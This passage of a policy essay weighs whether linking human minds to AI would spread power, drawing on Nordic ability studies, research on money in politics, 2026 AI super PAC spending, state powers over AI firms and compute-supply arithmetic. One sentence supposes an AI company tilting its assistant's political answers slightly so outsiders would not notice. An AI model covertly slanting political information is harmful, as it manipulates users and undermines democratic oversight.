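None of these researchers observed anyone whose ability had risen tenfold. Their tests could not have shown such a rise, because they rank people without measuring how many times as able one person is as another. An IQ of 140, for example, does not mean twice the ability of an IQ of 70. Advocates of neural coupling presumably mean that a linked person could produce ten times as much or solve much harder problems, which the army tests don't measure.

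The tests also cover a narrow range. Sweden's top grade covers the highest-scoring 4% of men, so the studies mostly compare people within about two standard deviations of the average. Beyond that range, the benefits of ability could level off, as they seemed to for Swedish wages, or grow, as they did for Finnish wages.

A related problem, called range restriction, makes ability look less important than it is among people who already hold power. Suppose a party nominates anyone who is either very able or very well connected. Its members of parliament will include able people without connections and well-connected people of ordinary ability, so comparing them might suggest that ability doesn't matter, even though it got half of them in. Ability may likewise still matter for chief executives, even though their scores explain so little of their pay.

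The biggest difficulty is that each study compares people at one moment, while the proposal would raise everyone's ability. An able young man gets ahead in Sweden partly because he is more able than others, and parliament would still have 349 seats if every Swede became more able.

The Finnish army kept the same grade boundaries on its cognitive test for years while conscripts' results improved. The average grade rose from about 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 by the mid-1990s, a gain equivalent to about 6 IQ points. In 1996 the army seems to have moved the boundaries, and the average fell to 5.17 although conscripts were still improving. Many of these men had become much better at the test without improving relative to their contemporaries. Keuschnigg and colleagues write that the income share of top earners has risen in all Western countries since the 1980s, which covers most of these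 men's working lives. The general rise in scores did not prevent income from becoming more concentrated, though many other things affect inequality, and better test results may not mean that people had become much more able.

Abler people gain a great deal of power *to* do things, as distinct from power over others. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that linked scores on the Finnish test to patents. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, against less than 1% of men below the median. Inventors, unlike politicians, do not compete for a fixed number of seats, so a world of augmented people could well have many more of them. They would still need someone to finance and manufacture their ideas.

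### Humans and other apes

Proponents of neural coupling could accept all these findings and reply that differences among humans are too small to be informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He granted that a poor professor may have a higher IQ than a billionaire chief executive, but noted that chimpanzees hold neither job. He added that the executive's social skills and enthusiasm are also products of the brain. In his view, people place a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but the two would be close together on a scale of all possible minds.

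The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, because humans have somewhat better brains. Musk's fear that humans will end up confined to small corners of the world rests on the same comparison. If the comparison holds, studies of Swedish men cover only a very narrow range of cognitive ability (an extreme case of range restriction), and a gain as large as the difference between apes and humans could bring enormous power.

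The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes how much of that power comes from individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans succeed because they learn from one another and so accumulate more knowledge over generations than anyone could work out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on a fern called nardoo, but didn't prepare it properly and died. Local Aboriginal people prepared it carefully, ate it safely and lived in the same place without difficulty. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the local people, but they lacked their inherited knowledge.

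Henrich also draws on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same problems to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on problems about learning from others. The timing of human history also fits Henrich's account. People with brains like ours have existed for around 300,000 years, but humans remained fairly rare until they began farming about 10,000 years ago.

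Yudkowsky's side can fairly reply that a two-year-old's brain is far from an adult's, so the toddlers' results don't show what adults could do. Chimpanzees raised at home alongside human children have never picked up anything like human language or technology, so human culture needed a better brain to begin. Henrich largely agrees, since he thinks culture and the brain evolved together. The remaining disagreement is about how much a bright individual can do without the knowledge others have accumulated.

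Neither account gives much reason to think that one augmented person among billions of others would be powerful. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right, a single person with an ape-to-human lead over everyone else could become very powerful. But the proposal would give the link to everybody, and any remaining lead would belong to whoever had the better AI. The gorilla comparison is also between species, and it doesn't explain why some humans have power over others. Members of Sweden's parliament have an average lead of 13 IQ points over the millions of people they make law for.

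If Henrich is right, an augmented person still depends on other people's tools, institutions and knowledge. Even a brilliant engineer can't build a chip factory alone. His account also gives the proposal some unexpected support, because larger and better-connected populations should accumulate knowledge faster, and the proposal would closely link billions of minds. That benefit would shrink if everyone used the same few models to think, because they would have less to learn from one another. A frontier model's weights contain a large part of what people have written down, so the model's owner can charge for knowledge that humanity built up together.

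### The size of the ability exponent

In the contest model, the exponent *a* sets how much ability counts and *b* sets how much capital counts. The Nordic results make it very unlikely that *a* is zero for elected office, but they don't determine its value. Under the bell-curve assumption above, each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies a Swedish man's odds of being in parliament by about 2.3. If one standard deviation counts as doubling his ability, *a* is about 1.2, because 2 to the power 1.2 is about 2.3. If doubling takes two standard deviations, *a* is about 2.4, and if it takes half of one, *a* is about 0.6. The choice among these values is arbitrary because the tests have no unit in which ability can double.

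The value of *a* also depends on what people are competing for. It seems to be high for invention and lower for running a large company, where noncognitive ability counts for nearly twice as much as cognitive ability. Zagorsky's results imply a value near zero for personal wealth, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The low value for wealth matters most because wealth is the other term in the model. If ability brought people wealth, augmenting people's minds would gradually spread capital too, and the proposal would depend much less on changes in ownership.

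Money also has little chance to outweigh ability in Swedish elections. Most campaign money comes from taxes and goes to parties, and Dal Bó and colleagues report that the vast majority of municipal candidates spent less than $600 on their own campaigns. In the model's terms, Swedish law keeps *b* low. Where campaigns cost millions, the same gain in ability could multiply a poor candidate's weight by just as much and still leave her far behind a rich one.

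## Capital and political influence

Swedish parties get most of their money from public funds, which closes one route from wealth to policy. Owners of capital can still lobby officials between elections, shape what the public hears about an issue, and choose where to invest. If these methods work well, the exponent *b* in the contest model is high, and the owners of AI will have great influence however able everyone else becomes. If voters and governments can overrule owners, the rival thesis is weaker than it looks.

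### How wealth reaches policy

In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a single super PAC network in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That equals 250,000 donations of $100.

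Lobbying shapes policy details that few voters follow. Lobbyists supply officials with information and sometimes draft the bills. The economist Mancur Olson explained why the public rarely organizes to oppose them. Suppose a rule against groundless disconnection would be worth $50 a year to each of a million AI subscribers and would cost one provider $50 million. Few subscribers would spend a week campaigning for $50, especially since they would benefit anyway if others did the work. The provider would hire lobbyists at once. Neural coupling might reduce the provider's advantage by making it easier for strangers to organize. Greater funding also doesn't guarantee success. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Congress and found that the better-funded side was only modestly more likely to win.

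Money can also keep an issue out of a campaign. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an ad that a pro-AI committee ran for a Texas congressional candidate. The ad promised to promote "American technology investment" and beat China but never mentioned AI, so it gave voters no chance to weigh the policy its funders cared about. This is close to Lukes's second dimension of power. An AI company also has an option that ordinary donors lack. If hundreds of millions of people ask its assistant about politics, the company could tilt the answers slightly, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

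The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have a "privileged position" even if it never lobbied or gave money. He reasoned that in a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire. Governments can forbid things, but they can't order a company to build a profitable factory, so they have to offer inducements. Because voters punish governments when jobs disappear, officials try to keep investors content and drop some proposals before anyone objects.

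Data centers fit this argument well. A governor who wants to tax them knows that the next one can be built in another state. Marciniak observes that the largest buyers of electricity are few enough to influence how utilities plan their networks, and can still choose which jurisdiction to build in.

Lindblom's argument is hard to test, because a proposal that officials never make leaves no record. It also applies less to buildings that already exist. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A foreign mining company can demand good terms before it digs a mine, but afterwards it can't take the mine away, so the host government can raise its taxes. A data center is a little like a mine, except that its chips lose their value within several years, so a government that imposed harsher terms on the owner would soon need to attract investment again. Research on taxes and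 public spending in rich democracies gives some reason to doubt Lindblom's argument too, because it finds that fiscal policy has largely followed middle-class interests despite rising inequality.

### Do the rich get the policies they want?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page produced the best-known estimate for the United States in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular federal policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, to represent the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

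The coefficients in the table measure how strongly each group's wishes predict a change in policy. The first column of figures shows the estimate for each group alone. The second shows the estimates with all three groups included, so each one accounts for what the other two groups wanted.

| Whose wishes | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
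| Economic elite | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to influence policy in a statistical model that leaves out the affluent, but their estimated influence falls to almost nothing once the affluent are included. With the other groups neutral, a proposed policy change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance stayed at about 30% whether few or most average citizens supported the change.

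People at the 90th percentile in Gilens and Page's data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so they were doctors and managers rather than owners of data centers. Gilens and Page argue that the truly wealthy must have even more influence, which is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. Their results for interest groups are more relevant to AI companies. The coefficient for influence on policy was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups, such as unions. An individual group of either kind had about the same influence, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute.

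Critics pointed out that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things. Across the policies, support in the two groups has a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 89.6% of the policies. Of the 185 policies on which they disagreed, the affluent won 98 (53%) and the middle won 87 (47%), a gap that chance could easily produce. But 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured were adopted, against 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

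Bashir (2015) challenged the near-zero coefficient. He generated artificial data in which average citizens' influence had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and found that the method still estimated essentially no influence in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that the fault lay in the simulation, which discarded about 95% of the artificial datasets and kept those in which average citizens' wishes happened to be weakly related to policy. When he removed that filter and one other step, the false result appeared in fewer than 1% of trials. This seems a good answer to the criticism of the coefficient, but it doesn't affect the count of who won the 185 disagreements, which Bashir also reported.

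Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* describes how politicians who listen only to the affluent can still follow the middle's priorities. In his hypothetical example, 72% of the middle and 60% of the affluent want more school funding, while 52% and 40%, respectively, want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on both issues, but school funding has more support in each, so a politician who followed only the affluent would put schools first, as the middle would. Enns calls this coincidental representation. He found much less of it between strong Democrats and strong Republicans, and he suspects that party divides matter more for policy than income does.

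Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, agrees that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but thinks it matters that they may not be the cause of those outcomes. He also found that affluent people were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured become law. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison rested on 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. According to the abstract of Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), reproduced in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026), earlier researchers went wrong by looking only at policies on which income groups differed. That choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which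 a pattern in the full data disappears or reverses in a subset.

The critics have the better evidence on who gets the policies they want. Who causes those policies is still an open question, and it may matter more for people linked to AI. Average citizens who get their way only because the affluent agree with them are in much the same position as the subjects of Pettit's kind master. That agreement could also end. In the years Gilens and Page studied, most people in both income groups lived mainly on wages. If AI moved a large share of income from wages to capital, the owners of capital and everyone else might disagree far more often about taxes and regulation.

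### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wanted a single, light set of federal rules that would override state laws. Its main donors included Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter rules. One of its groups had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

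| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races then uncalled | 10 |

These figures, from NDTV Profit, are weak evidence of which network was more persuasive, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Individual races are better evidence, and neither network did consistently better in them. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points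 two years earlier.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Musk, the largest donor, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly every statewide race. National feeling against the governing party explains part of this result, as does the unpopularity of AI. Two-thirds of voters in exit polls expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers.

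Money may matter most in primaries, because voters know less about the candidates and can't rely on party labels. Leading the Future seems to have thought so. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group spent $27.4 million on primaries, about half of its total. But its victory over Bores mobilized its opponents, and Brockman called off a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested.

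Donors can also back a winning candidate and not get the policy they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, Gilens notes that Linda McMahon, a wrestling executive, spent $100 million of her own money on a failed run for the Senate. He argues that such defeats are misleading about the political influence of the wealthy, because federal policy followed the preferences of affluent Americans for decades even while rich candidates lost.

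The legislative process also favors those who want to block new laws. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Opponents can block such rules with 41 senators, without persuading any of that 80%.

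The owners of AI have differing political interests, though. Anthropic and Brockman funded opposing sides, and their spending on Bores largely cancelled out. Proponents of pluralism can take only limited comfort from this, since both networks promote AI and drew mostly on technology fortunes. Voters can decide questions that divide the companies, but a question on which all the companies agree, such as whether they should keep ownership of their models, may never reach the ballot.

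### Rules that companies accept

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press called the arrangement self-policing. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. By Pettit's standard it changes very little, because the companies can stop complying when they choose. It might still be useful if auditors publish what they find, since voters and legislators would then know more.

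OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly backed two California bills. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. A company's support for a bill is hard to interpret, because the company may want the rule on its merits or may hope to head off a harsher one. If the bills become law, the state and the companies will have wanted the same outcome, so the outcome won't show which of them has power. Enns raised the same problem about income groups.

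### What governments can do to AI companies

Defenders of state power can cite Hale's point that the state enforces property rights, including an AI company's claim to its chips and weights. The state can also tax the company, fine it, shut it down or seize its property. A founder's special shares don't protect him from a court order, and no AI company has an army. Data centers are easy to find and switch off because they are large and fixed in place and use a lot of electricity. On this view, people who fear the owners of compute should worry about who controls the government.

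Governments have many legal powers over AI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

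They have used some powers too:

- Texas paused grid approvals for data centers, which holds up new capacity but leaves existing machines running.
- Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centers, and Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs for them so that they carry more of the risk of building new infrastructure, as Marciniak reports. An environmental court in Chile required the assessment of one project to take account of the effects of climate change.
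- The US government has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026, it took Claude Fable 5 offline with a letter.
- In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company that Jack Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had recently criticized them in a speech. In 2025, they reportedly told leading technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips.

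Ant Group is probably the clearest case on the list of political power overriding capital. Its initial public offering would have been the largest ever, and Jack Ma could not save it.

Democracies make it harder for the state to control companies. When President Truman seized the American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. The limits that protect companies also protect everyone else, because a government strong enough to treat any company as China treated Ant could treat its critics the same way. The state's greater power over companies like Google therefore won't reassure people who fear concentrated power.

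Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by the computer scientist and AI safety researcher Boaz Barak, takes a position between the two theses. Barak accepts that ever larger systems push AI towards a few owners and calls concentrated power a possible default. He denies that it is inevitable, because legislators and institutions can choose how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual freedom. He also doesn't want the government or a careful company to be in sole charge. He seems right that legislators can make this trade-off, but whether they will depends partly on how wealth reaches them.

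### Powers on paper and powers in use

An unused legal power can still influence behavior, even though Dahl called the base of power inert. A company may obey the EU's rules to avoid a fine from the Commission. But the number of powers in a statute is poor evidence of how much influence a government has, since the government may be unwilling to use them.

Nvidia's trade with China shows how a company can push back against government restrictions. In April 2025, the US government extended its licence requirement to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump. In July, the government said it would grant the licences. The government held the formal power throughout, and the public record doesn't show whether it relented because of Huang's lobbying or because it wanted a concession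 from China.

Dependence may also weaken a state's control over AI companies. If ministries, hospitals and armed forces run on a few companies' models, a government that ordered those models shut down would hurt itself. By Emerson's rule, the companies' power over the state would grow with each service the state couldn't replace. The state could limit this power by using several suppliers or owning some compute itself.

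Governments are also much better at stopping things than at supplying them. The American government could switch off Fable 5, but no government could have made Anthropic build it. This matters for people with a neural link, who need the service to continue. Their own government could order a domestic provider to reconnect them. If the data center were in another country, their government could fine or ban the provider, but neither would restore the link.

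### Votes, force and capital

Voters, governments and owners hold different kinds of leverage, and each relies on the others to make it work.

| Leverage | What its holders can do | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Replace officeholders and, in some places, pass or block measures directly | Officials who carry out the result, and reliable information |
| Force | Stop, fine, imprison or seize | Officials who obey, money to pay them, and usually courts that agree |
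| Capital | Decide what to build and where, whom to serve, and whose campaign to fund | Laws that protect property, and people willing to buy and work |

One kind of power has overridden another only if the two sides clearly wanted different things and one got its way without giving up anything of similar value. Votes would override capital if a legislature passed a law that AI companies had openly fought, regulators enforced it, and the companies complied without getting an exemption. Capital would override votes if candidates won on a promise to regulate AI and then dropped it after companies threatened to invest elsewhere. Capital would override force if a government withdrew an order because of the same threat. Force would override votes if officials ignored an election result.

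By this standard the midterms were a defeat for several very rich donors, but they don't show that votes override capital, because the new Congress hasn't passed anything yet. If it fails to regulate AI, the 60-vote rule might explain the failure just as well as company money. State legislatures could be a clearer test, since most pass bills by simple majority. If similar AI bills had equal public support everywhere, but passed mainly in states with few data centers and failed in states competing to attract them, Lindblom's explanation would be hard to reject.

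## Compute supply for augmenting everyone

Even if voters or governments made the owners of AI share it, there might not be enough compute for everyone. Premise 2 of the proposal, that neural coupling would put each person on a par with the most capable AI, holds only if there are enough chips to run that AI for all 8.2 billion people. Whether there are enough is mostly a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on who owns them.

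### How many tokens the newest chips could produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world could generate if its newest Nvidia chips only served one large model, Kimi K2.6. This model has a trillion weights and was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index. The estimate covers all the GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips that made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch assumes that the chips sit in racks of 72 and that each rack works as one machine.

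A rack processes a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores the results in memory. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it moves the model's weights from memory to the processors, along with the stored results for all the text so far. Prefill is limited by how fast the processors calculate, and decoding by how fast the memory can supply data.

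Suppose the input is 8,000 tokens long and the answer is 1,000. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 readings, or 0.87 seconds. That time is the same for one user as for several hundred, so the rack saves a great deal by answering many users together, in a batch. Each extra user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of data movement and 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. Because the rack can calculate for one batch while it waits for memory on another, the time for a batch of *B* users is roughly:

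time = the larger of (869 + 0.5*B*) and 1.5*B* milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users. Below that, adding a user takes very little extra time. Above it, calculation is the bottleneck, and the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second, no matter how many more users are added. Epoch's fuller version of the model, which includes speculative decoding, gives a little over 600,000. In speculative decoding, a small language model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass.

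Chips don't reach their advertised speeds in practice, so Epoch compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same basic design. The predictions fit best if chips reach 65% of their advertised calculating speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction lowered Epoch's estimate of a GB200 rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second.

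Context length, the amount of text the model has to process at once, affects the total far more. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and its inputs include files and its own earlier steps, so they are much longer than those in a short chat.

| Length of input, for a 1,000-token answer | Output of all the chips, tokens a second | Equal share per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 210,000 tokens |
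| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 63,000 tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 5,300 tokens |

Epoch gives a range of 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for each person on earth. The low end is about 4,000 English words a day. It is increasingly the relevant end, because long agent sessions now dominate the inference that providers run for customers, as Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report. Their benchmark also suggests that Epoch's long-context figure is too low, because Epoch treated every request as new, while agent sessions can reuse more than 95% of the stored input from one step to the next. Reuse saves most of the prefill, but decoding, where memory is the bottleneck, still has to read the stored results for each token.

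Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. Epoch left out about 60% of the world's compute, which makes its total too low, although many of those chips are older or less suited to a model this large. It also assumed that every chip is always working, which makes its total too high, because chips that serve people directly are less busy at some hours. The largest test runs it used were much smaller than a full rack, so the correction is least certain at the scale that matters most.

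### A million tokens a day each

Today's heaviest users are a rough guide to how many tokens a linked person would use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If they entered about 25 tokens for each one the model produced, as Epoch assumes, that comes to around 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

If 8.2 billion people each used 1 million output tokens a day, they would need about 95 billion tokens a second. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the length Epoch assumed for Meta, the chips can supply 6 billion. Demand would be about sixteen times supply, even if nobody used those chips for training, search or advertising. Epoch estimates that the world's inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, which would close the gap in a little over two years.

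Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. If everyone had that many tokens a day, the gap would be about 400-fold and would take nearly five years to close. Apple's figure is a ceiling that few engineers may reach, but people who used AI to help them think all day might well use more than an engineer does now.

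More recent data suggest that the growth rate is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while compute measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The two differ because newer chips have improved faster in memory and communication between chips than in raw calculation.

| Use per person per day | Tokens needed a second | Gap at the end of 2025 | Years to close at 2.6× | Years to close at 3.4× | Years to close at 4.6× |
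|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95 billion | 16-fold | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 25 million | 2.4 trillion | 400-fold | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Reaching the last row would take several more years of growth at a pace that may not last. Technology companies' spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require more than doubling that spending every year. Four doublings would take it to $16 trillion, about a seventh of present world output. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

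Manufacturing could slow the growth of compute supply sooner. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. They can't grow much by taking supplies from other industries, so memory makers and packaging plants would have to expand at the same time.

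The example also uses a model that is behind the frontier. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch's capabilities index, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and 8 points behind GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. On that guess, giving everyone 1 million tokens of GPT-5.5 a day would leave a gap of about 60 times. This comparison is fairer because Premise 2 requires everyone to have something like the best model.

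An equal share is a generous assumption. According to Epoch's customs data, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The United States therefore has roughly sixty times as much of this compute per person as the rest of the world, though much of it serves customers abroad.

### A chip for every person

In September 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told CNBC that every person should have a dedicated graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future* reports that he put the total at about 10 billion and said the industry was about a thousand times short of that. He reasoned that AI agents would work for people continuously, including while they slept.

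By 2026, Greg Brockman no longer expected the world to have one GPU per person soon. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he still called that "a good baseline", but said the industry was thinking of 10 million GPUs, perhaps 50 million, and that getting to one per person "is not in anyone's cards".

Independent estimates agree with Brockman that compute is scarce, though he has an interest in stressing this because OpenAI has to persuade investors to pay for data centers. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, or one for every 410 people. At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, one for each person would cost about $280 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but not nearly enough to make this affordable.

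Electricity would be at least as hard to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that more than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, so each needs about two-thirds of a kilowatt. For 8.2 billion people that is 5.5 terawatts. A data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, because of cooling, networking and other equipment. The total would be about 11 terawatts. The world generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which is an average of 3.7 terawatts, so one H100-class chip per person, running constantly, would take three times all the electricity now produced. (TechRadar mentions petawatts, or thousands of terawatts, which is far too high.)

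Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but also that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which implies a gain nearer 30%. At those rates, the same computing power for everyone would need a tenth of the electricity it would need today after about seven to nine years.

Most uses require much less than a dedicated chip, though. By Epoch's calibrated figures, one chip could serve about 160 people at once if their requests were short and each received 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch considers acceptable. With inputs of 25,000 tokens it could serve about 50 people, and with 128,000 about four. Sharing also greatly changes the energy estimate. The 3.4 million chips in Epoch's analysis draw roughly 7 gigawatts, including the rest of the data center. At the same efficiency, supplying everyone with 1 million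 tokens a day would take about 110 gigawatts, or 3% of the world's electricity. Building that much capacity would be an enormous project, but countries could plausibly complete it over some years. Supplying 25 million tokens a day would take about 2.7 terawatts, or nearly three-quarters of the world's electricity.

Better hardware may sharply reduce the power needed. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that the company's new Vera Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. Nvidia took the measurements itself, and "up to" describes the best case. If the full gain held everywhere, even 25 million tokens a day for everyone would need only about 90 gigawatts, and the number of chips would be a tighter limit than power.

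### How much help this would buy

Token counts are a poor measure of how much work gets done. In 2025, Epoch AI tried to convert tokens into "digital workers", the number of human employees whose output OpenAI's systems could match on tasks the AI could do.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on the chips it used for inference, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and the number of ChatGPT messages. It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may accomplish less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining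 the two methods, Epoch's median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

OpenAI's inference chips were about 3% of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2025. If all 16 million had done the same work equally well, they would have supplied about 230 million digital workers, or one for every 35 people. An equal share would be about fourteen minutes of a digital worker's day. Epoch's interval is very wide. Scaled up the same way, it runs from one worker for every 600 people to slightly more than one per person.

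Comparing chips with the brain instead gives a much lower number. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's inference chips matched about 100,000 people. Estimates of the brain's speed are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so this is weaker evidence than the token counts, but it is a reason not to rely on the upper end of the range.

Fourteen minutes a day of free use could still be valuable to someone who only occasionally needs a legal letter, a diagnosis or a working piece of software, but it is far less than thinking with a frontier AI all day. It is also an average, and a small group could use most of the supply. By Epoch's estimate, the 14 million or so software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as Meta's or Apple's employees are thought to. The top of that range is two-thirds of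 the 6 billion the newest chips can produce, and these engineers are less than 0.2% of humanity.

### Falling prices and a moving frontier

Proponents' best argument on supply, and a fair one, is that all of this holds the model fixed, while developers keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) assembled a large dataset of what it cost to run benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline comes from better chips and competition. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, at MIT, tried to remove both effects and estimated that better algorithms alone make inference three to ten times as efficient each year. They describe the work as in progress and stress its uncertainty.

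If that rate continued alongside the growth in capacity, the supply of AI at the level of Kimi K2.6 would grow 10- to 34-fold a year. The sixteen-fold gap would close in about a year, and the 400-fold gap in two to three. So even if the buildout slowed, the world would quite likely have enough compute before the end of the decade to give everyone constant use of something as good as the best models of 2025. Unless efficiency stops improving, there will eventually be enough compute to give everyone AI at any fixed level of ability.

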